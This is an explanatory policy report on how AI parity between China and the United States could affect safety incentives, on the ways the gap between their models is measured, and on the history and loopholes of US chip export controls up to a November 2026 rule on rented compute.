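# How AI Parity Between China and the United States Would Change Safety Incentives and Export Controls

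## What parity between China and the United States would mean

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. American companies lead, and the best Chinese models reach the same level some months later. China also has far less of the specialised hardware these models need, partly because American law restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese buyers.

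If Chinese AI became as good as American AI, would developers and governments take more care with the technology, or less? Would the restrictions on chip exports still make sense?

Analysts disagree about how parity would affect AI safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, predicts that companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) instead blame the belief in a race, which they think weakens safety regardless of who is ahead. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) see at least some pressure toward greater caution. In their account, both governments fear models that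 can find and exploit software flaws on their own, and this fear is nudging them toward common rules on who may use the strongest models.

Part of the trouble is that "as good as" can mean several things. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these models are made.

### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a model can lose this status as better ones appear. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the program examples, and an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors in the output.

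The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

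This computing power is usually called compute. Training uses a great deal of it, and so does inference, which means running the finished model for its users. Newer models use more compute per question because they write out intermediate steps before answering. A developer therefore has to divide its chips between customers, experiments and the training of the next model, and a shortage affects all three.

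A cheaper way to get a good model is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This works even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights secret, as long as the student's developer can query the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it requires an existing teacher. A country that relied on distillation alone could follow the leader closely but would struggle to overtake it.

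Developers also choose how to release their models. Users reach a closed model through an app or a paid connection, so the company can watch for misuse, patch the model or withdraw it. The company publishes the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes closed models as the usual American choice and open-weight models as the choice of many leading Chinese developers, although Anthropic sees signs that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

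Open release cannot be undone. Safeguards are easier to remove from a model once its weights are public, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that altered versions become hard to trace as they spread. Under parity, even strong safeguards on an American company's model would not prevent misuse of an equally capable model that anyone can download.

### Models, compute and adoption

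Parity means that neither country has a lasting lead, but a claim of parity has to specify what is being compared. Parity in models would mean that the best model from each country can do the same things. Parity in compute would mean that developers in each country have access to similar amounts of computing power. Parity in adoption would mean that companies, governments, armed forces and foreign customers get as much use out of Chinese AI as out of American AI.

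An example with invented numbers shows how two countries can have parity in models but not in compute. Suppose that training a frontier model ties up 10,000 chips, and that American developers have 100,000 chips and Chinese developers have 20,000. Each side trains one model, and the two models are equally good. The American side has five times as many chips in total, but after setting aside those used for training, it has nine times as many for users and experiments (90,000 against 10,000). American companies could therefore serve nine times as many people with a model of the same quality, or run nine times as many AI agents to develop the next one.

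If Chinese factories and hospitals also put their 10,000 chips to good use right away, while American firms used most of theirs for trivial tasks, China could match or lead the United States in adoption with a fraction of the hardware.

Something like this unevenness already exists. Goujon and colleagues divide the technology into eight layers, from raw materials to finished applications, and compare China with a bloc of rich democracies led by the United States. They rate the two sides as at parity in AI models, with the bloc dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing and China dominant in connected devices, such as robots and vehicles. These ratings need careful reading because the bloc is considerably stronger than the United States alone, and the rating for models combines their performance with how widely people use them.

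Colin Kahl argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that an edge in one area does not automatically carry over to the others. He expects an "asymmetric" outcome in which each country leads in some areas. In an earlier piece, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races, including one to innovate and one to work AI into the economy. Anthropic ranks model ability above everything else because it drives much of the rest, but allows that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

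Beijing could be content with parity in AI adoption while Chinese developers pursue parity in models. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, an AI with something like the full range of human abilities. The companies may see it differently. The founder of Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, recommitted the firm to general intelligence in a July 2026 memo that Goujon and colleagues cite.

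### Ties, and models that outsiders cannot see

Headlines about China "catching up" are usually based on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test scores or users' votes. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched the leading American model on one such leaderboard. The gap has moved back and forth since, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index.

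A tie of that sort can result from release timing alone. Suppose Chinese developers match every American model after the same fixed lag. Whenever American companies go longer than that without a new release, the ranking will show a tie until the next American model comes out, even though the lag has not changed. Lasting parity would have to survive several rounds of releases on both sides and hold outside the tests. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that distilled models can resemble students drilled for an exam, who score well but have learned less.

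Rankings also cover only the models that outsiders can use. In April 2026, Anthropic limited a preview of its Mythos model to selected technology and security companies because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). By November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were telling Mills that some unreleased models might be too dangerous ever to sell (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). So a Chinese developer could match every model on the American market and still be behind the models American companies use internally.

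Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half thought companies would keep models capable of doing AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One said a company might train a large model, never release it, and distill it into cheaper models for customers.

The models that companies have not released may well matter most. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats internal use as "upstream" of public release, since companies use their strongest systems to speed up the research behind later products. Governments and rivals have to guess how capable these systems are, and they can guess too high or too low. An American company that is privately well ahead might have months to spare for safety tests while politicians look at a tied leaderboard and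 demand speed. More openness would help prevent such mistakes. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) favour disclosure in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, but warn that news of a company shifting compute to internal research could push its competitors to do the same.

### The main actors, and what a license requirement is

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American developers.
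- DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu AI (GLM) are among the leading Chinese ones.
- Nvidia, an American company, designs the AI chips that most of the dispute is about.
- Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative.
- TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print them.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls.
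- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government.
- China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, sets the national plan for spreading AI through the economy, called "AI+".

Export controls work mostly through license requirements. A company that wants to send a listed item, such as an advanced chip, to a listed country or buyer must first apply to BIS. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, so the same requirement can stop nearly every sale or very few. In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. A government facing parity could therefore adjust the controls as well as keep or scrap them. It could change what the controls cover, as BIS did in November 2026 when it extended the rules to computing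 power that Chinese companies rent abroad, or change only how often it approves licenses.

### From chips to incentives and back

Most arguments about parity share a chain of reasoning, even when they reach opposite conclusions. Inputs such as chips, talent, electricity and money determine the gap between the two countries. The gap shapes incentives by changing how much a company or a government thinks it would lose by going slowly. Those incentives affect how much time, money and compute developers devote to safety, what laws pass, and how strict trade controls are. These results in turn affect the gap, because trade controls change who gets chips, and safety work uses chips and months that could have gone into a stronger model.

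In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, an argument that opponents of AI safety laws were making. He thought a secure lead would let the United States adopt such laws without falling behind. By the autumn of 2026 this view had grown into a programme. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) combined coordination with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains why pacing and export controls go together. If the United States can safely slow down only when China does too, then a case for pacing is also a case for the strictest controls.

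Each step in this argument is disputed. On how inputs affect the gap between the two countries, Anthropic holds that compute decides nearly everything, while Arbel and Tokson respond that knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson do acknowledge that leads in advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. This suggests that a lead in chips could outlast a lead in models.

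A smaller gap may not change incentives much, since American officials invoked the race even when their country was plainly ahead. Arbel and Tokson quote the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Such remarks could mean that the pressure would get worse at parity, or that it is already about as strong as it can get. Amodei's September essay blames commercial incentives for the race to the bottom, and those operate between American companies with or without China, so a Chinese equal might add one more competitor to a contest already under way.

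People who agree on the incentives still disagree about policy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead can cover. Lifland proposes pausing AI research early, partly to show China that America is serious, and then bargaining hard for an international deal. Anthropic thinks talks go best when America has a large advantage. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others maintain that tighter export controls would only hurry China toward making its own chips, while Anthropic finds little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will catch up.

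Whether parity would last depends partly on an unsettled question about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their own successors with less and less human work. Rhodium Group asks whether self-improvement with no human work would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or play out gradually. If Anthropic is right that an advantage in compute compounds, parity would be unstable, and whichever country got ahead could pull away permanently. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity limiting progress and rivals entering the same cycle soon afterwards. In that case the two countries would end up near parity anyway, and export controls could affect when that happens more than whether it does.

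## How the gap between Chinese and American models is measured

Estimates made in 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones ranged from a few weeks to nine months. Most came from ratings based on users' votes, indices that combine many tests, or government tests that include unpublished tasks.

These methods can give very different results for the same model. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the "commanding" American lead was gone. Within a week, British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking.

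### Ratings from users' votes

On the website Arena, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. An algorithm uses many such votes to calculate an Elo rating for each model, a type of score originally used to rank chess players. It sets the ratings so that the differences between them match the voting results as closely as possible.

If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). With a 25-point lead, voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time, so someone who tried each model a few times would probably not notice a difference. A 100-point lead gives about 64%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%.

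Win rates depend only on the differences between Elo ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave all the win rates unchanged, so it makes little sense to express an Elo gap as a percentage, though people do. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported "near parity" from Stanford University's AI Index 2026, which gave the gap between the top American and Chinese models as 2.7%. Earlier editions of the AI Index took this comparison from Arena ratings. If the 2026 edition did the same, 2.7% of a rating of about 1,500 would be about 40 points, or a 56% win rate for the higher-rated model. If every rating were 1,000 points higher, the same 40 points would be a gap of 1.6%.

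Votes also reflect people's preferences, which are only partly about ability. Few voters can check a long proof or spot a security flaw in a program. Both models can answer many everyday requests well, so the vote may depend on tone or layout. Two models with similar ratings can therefore differ a lot on hard tasks.

Under this method, parity would mean win rates close to 50% between the best models of each country on requests in general, with the lead changing hands over several rounds of releases. K3 was the first Chinese model to take first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, according to The Decoder. Its 48-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 implies a 57% win rate, but only for that kind of work.

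### Test scores converted into months

The research group Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from scores on over 45 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or tasks. A simple average would be unfair because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have scores on all of them, so Epoch uses item response theory, a technique from research on school exams. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that this method jointly estimates how capable each AI model is, how hard each benchmark is, and how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The estimates are chosen to reproduce all the scores as closely as possible. A model's estimated capability is its index score.

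To turn these scores into a lag, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score on a given day and found the last time the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The time since then was the lag for that day. Epoch repeated this for every day from 2023, when it had scores for both countries, to December 2025. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag followed the March 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

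Measured this way, the lag grows by one day each day until Chinese developers release a better model, and then it drops suddenly. The lag on any given day therefore depends partly on release timing, as do ties on leaderboards.

Epoch also found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight index points behind the best closed ones. This fairly approximates the gap between the two countries, since nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate gaining eight points would take about seven months, not four. The estimates differ because progress comes in jumps, and a jump just before the measurement makes the lag found by looking back shorter than the trend would suggest.

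The scores are also uncertain. scaling01 calculated a preliminary index score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That interval spans nearly four months of progress at the trend rate.

Parity on Epoch's index would mean that the best Chinese and American models usually scored within a point of each other, and that Chinese developers sometimes reached a new high score first.

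### Why a small percentage can mean many months

In October 2026, several outlets reported that the American lead had shrunk to 3%, the lowest on record. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the Bloomberg news company. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public test of questions, puzzles and tasks, while the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the higher score. By the same measure, the gap was 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 6% in June.

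A percentage gap like this does not show how many months of progress it represents. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 145.3. The scores are less than 6% apart, but the frontier is rising by 14 points a year, so the difference amounts to about seven and a half months of progress. A 3% gap would still be about four months.

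The percentage-point gap between models also shrinks as a test gets too easy, because when the best models solve nearly everything, the leader has little room to pull away. Comparing failures instead can help. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more. The result is still close, and Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea reasonably called the two models comparable on this test. He also warned that such rankings change.

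### Government tests on unpublished tasks

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluates Chinese models under instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan. It downloads the weights of open-weight Chinese models and runs them on its own cloud servers, and it uses closed American models through paid APIs. For tasks that require a model to act over many steps, every model gets the same software tools and the same limit on how much text it can read and write.

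In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to its overall set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Developers had little or no access to two of the nine. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, requires a model to rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

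CAISI combines the results using a simpler version of Epoch's method. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula, with a task in place of the opposing player. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

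DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The widely quoted eight-month lag comes from this comparison.

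The results vary widely by test. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro was at most three percentage points behind GPT-5.5. But it solved only 44% of PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and 46% of the abstract puzzles, compared with 79%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old.

CAISI found a shorter lag in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Zhipu AI released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. At hacking it was level with an Anthropic model from February, a lag of four months. Two models are too few to conclude that the gap was closing. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek's model, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

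Outsiders cannot check whether unpublished tasks are fair. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, because its duties include helping to advance American leadership in AI. As one precaution, it reproduced DeepSeek's and Zhipu's published scores on a public science test before relying on its own setup, which makes it unlikely that it ran the models badly.

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. This is sensible for comparing what each country can build. But an ordinary customer could find a smaller difference between the models than CAISI did, because the safeguards may block the customer's requests.

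CAISI's tests would indicate parity only if the best Chinese and American models had ability scores with overlapping margins of error and were level on both unpublished and familiar tasks. In May, the scores were 460 points apart, each with a margin of error of 28 points either way.

### Why Kimi K3 got such different results

K3 is useful for comparing the methods because so many people tested it within days. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Outside testers soon added their own results. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, covers a private test of office work with thousands of input files. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute,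 provides the hacking results.

| Test (July 2026) | Kimi K3 | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end code, users' votes (Elo) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) | The Decoder |
| Office work, private tasks (Elo) | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) | Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch's index, preliminary for K3 | 155.5 | 160 (Fable 5) | scaling01 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | about 39% | close to 90% for some | The Decoder |
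| Simulated attack on a company network, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 (most capable at hacking) | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Browser flaws turned into the most serious kind of attack, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average (most capable at hacking) | UK AISI and CAISI |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Twenty-four of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks involved images or multi-step work with software tools. By scaling01's count, none of the 35 covered hacking, biology or chemistry, and there was little serious mathematics. The independent testers found the largest gaps in hacking and hard mathematics.

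An index that combines many tests still has this problem, because someone has to choose the tests and decide how much each one counts. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July. scaling01 calculated K3's lag as about one and a half months using that index, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months using Epoch's. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because it accounts for each test's difficulty, and regards the other as a measure of everyday usefulness. A company choosing a coding assistant might still care more about the shorter lag, while a government worried about cyberattacks would do better to look at the hacking tests directly.

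Developers' own scores are another source of error. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a statistical study covering 447 models, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model and test. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. If both sides exaggerate equally, the gap between them hardly changes, but comparing a Chinese developer's own score with an independent score for an American model distorts it. SPAR also found that the gap in March 2026 ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the metric.

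Developers can also tune a model to the kinds of questions in well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice and notes that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. But K3's success was not all test preparation. It came second on the private office test, whose tasks Moonshot could not have trained on, with a rating that implies a 46% win rate against Fable 5. However, it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

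There was a real case for saying China had caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said so in the title of a report, arguing that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes the report). On Artificial Analysis' index, K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 37 and seven days old. The joint hacking tests are hard to reconcile with a general claim of parity, though they covered one field and the testers called them preliminary.

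### Unreleased models and the estimates of late 2026

All three methods usually date a model from its release, which can come months after its developer starts using it. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and selected outside organisations got access on April 7. Fable 5, which scaling01 puts at almost the same level, became public in June. The lag of a Chinese model that matched them would vary by up to three and a half months depending on which date is used. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, so correcting only the American dates would exaggerate the gap. Testers would need to know when companies on both sides finished their best models to establish parity with any confidence.

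New American releases widened the gap in the autumn. On December 8, American models held all of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis' index, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January, but part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives unpublished tasks 60% of the weight and is not comparable with the old one, on which K3 had scored 57. Still, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. The 18-point gap is 28% of the top score, whereas reports two months earlier had put the gap on LiveBench at 3%.

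Estimates of the gap in months also diverged. In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the lag at two to three months, as quoted in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese developers might end up as much as nine months behind. Because this warning was about a possible future lag, it does not contradict the lower measurements from earlier in the year.

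The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu AI had not released its next flagship model in November as planned. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Under Epoch's method, each month of delay adds a month to the lag unless another Chinese developer releases a better model in the meantime.

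A lag measured by looking back can also differ from the time China needs to catch up. scaling01 put K3 about five months behind, but extending the Chinese trend line suggested that Chinese models would not reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. That projection assumes past trends continue. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone considering a deliberate American slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if it happened. Chinese developers build partly on American models, for instance through distillation, so a slowdown might slow them too. If they could keep up their pace without that help and American progress stopped, they would catch up within about a year on scaling01's projection.

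## What the US export controls restrict

American export controls cover finished AI chips, chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory, chips that foreign factories make to Chinese designs, and, since November 2026, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese buyers have gotten around most of these controls, sometimes legally, and the US wrote several of the later rules to block the routes they used.

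BIS can require a license even for goods made abroad with American technology or tools, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia can therefore need American permission. Each license requirement has a review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under "case-by-case review" they start without that presumption.

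Under most of these rules, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. The main restrictions also cover Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

### Finished AI chips

The first broad controls date from October 2022. One part covered advanced chips and supercomputers, and the other covered chipmaking, according to the *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A seller needed a license to send a chip to China if the chip exceeded limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-exchange limit, which brought both chips under the controls.

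Since then the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, the most restricted class includes chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main limit.

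The 2023 revision also stopped Chinese companies from avoiding the license requirement by buying through subsidiaries in other countries. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply those subsidiaries, wherever they are located. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 because, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the retreat from a later rule had left the point unclear.

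That later rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and it added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Crowell & Moring (2025), the administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries. But BIS did not formally remove it until November 2026, so for 18 months companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

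In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on sales to China. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits, but its most powerful Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer, do not. Chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which prevents companies from designing new ones to fit just under the limits.

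The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s within the United States, it could send at most 300,000 to China and Macau. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year.

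Oddly, the rule allows case-by-case review for H200s that a Chinese company wants to install in Shanghai, but sets a presumption of denial if the company wants the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia.

Smugglers usually work through a buyer outside China, who orders the chips for a permitted destination and then sends them on to China. BIS leaves much of the checking to the sellers. In its May 2025 guidance, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS tells them to get written confirmation from the data center that it can run the servers, and to look more closely at sites that can power more than 10 megawatts of servers. A site of that size could give Chinese developers enough chips to train AI models.

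### Chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory

The 2022 rule required licenses for sending chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories that produce advanced chips, because controls on finished chips would matter much less if China could make enough good chips itself. Chinese chipmakers have got around this mainly by buying machines from the Netherlands and Japan that those countries restrict less tightly, and by ordering equipment for factories that officially make older kinds of chips.

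In December 2024 BIS tightened the equipment rules and added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Without HBM, a Chinese AI processor is of little use for large models, even if Huawei designs the rest of it well. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones, covering memory, machines and related software. The rule also extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made products, so SK Hynix and Samsung, the South Korean companies that make most of the world's HBM, now need a license to sell it to China.

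Chinese companies had months of warning and bought large stocks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the rule restricting it took effect. The rule also does not cover memory already built into a finished chip, so a buyer could import chips too weak to need a license and remove the memory.

### Chinese designs at foreign foundries

Many companies design chips but have a foundry such as TSMC make them, and another company may then package them. A Chinese designer can get a foundry to make restricted chips by hiding the chips' purpose or who will receive them. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one inside a Huawei AI processor.

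BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip. They need a license to ship it to a restricted customer unless they can overcome that presumption. They can do so if the designer has approved or authorised status with BIS, or if a trusted foundry or packaging company confirms that the chip is too small to be a powerful AI processor. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, one version of this test requires a finished chip shipped in 2027 to contain no HBM and fewer than 35 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H200.

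The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers if they or their parent companies are located in countries where AI chips need a license. More Chinese designers will therefore need approval from BIS before a foreign foundry can deliver their chips. A front company that conceals its Chinese owner could still evade the rule, so the foundry's checks on its customers remain important.

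### Rented compute and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not buy a chip could usually rent it legally. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that the agency's regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

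*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, while BIS is still collecting comments until January 19, 2027. Unusually, officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

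The rule regulates the supply of chips to data centers and still does not treat renting as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center abroad needs a license if they know that the data center will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Significant means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the license requirement just by not asking who will use the compute.

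Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later reassigns them to Chinese customers. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements or a worse status in the export control system.

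### One developer in Malaysia, before and after

In October 2026, a Chinese developer that wanted 2,000 H200s could arrange for a Malaysian data center company with no Chinese owners to buy the chips and rent them out. The Malaysian company could order them without a license because neither the buyer nor the country was restricted. The developer could then log in from Beijing and train a model. Neither company needed permission from BIS as long as the work did not serve weapons programmes or military intelligence.

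After November 19, the same order needs a license for two reasons. The first is that the chips are going to Malaysia. The second is that the customer is Chinese and its order is well over the threshold, since 2,000 H200s have a combined TPP of almost 32 million. Signing the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore would not help, because the rule is based on the customer's ultimate parent.

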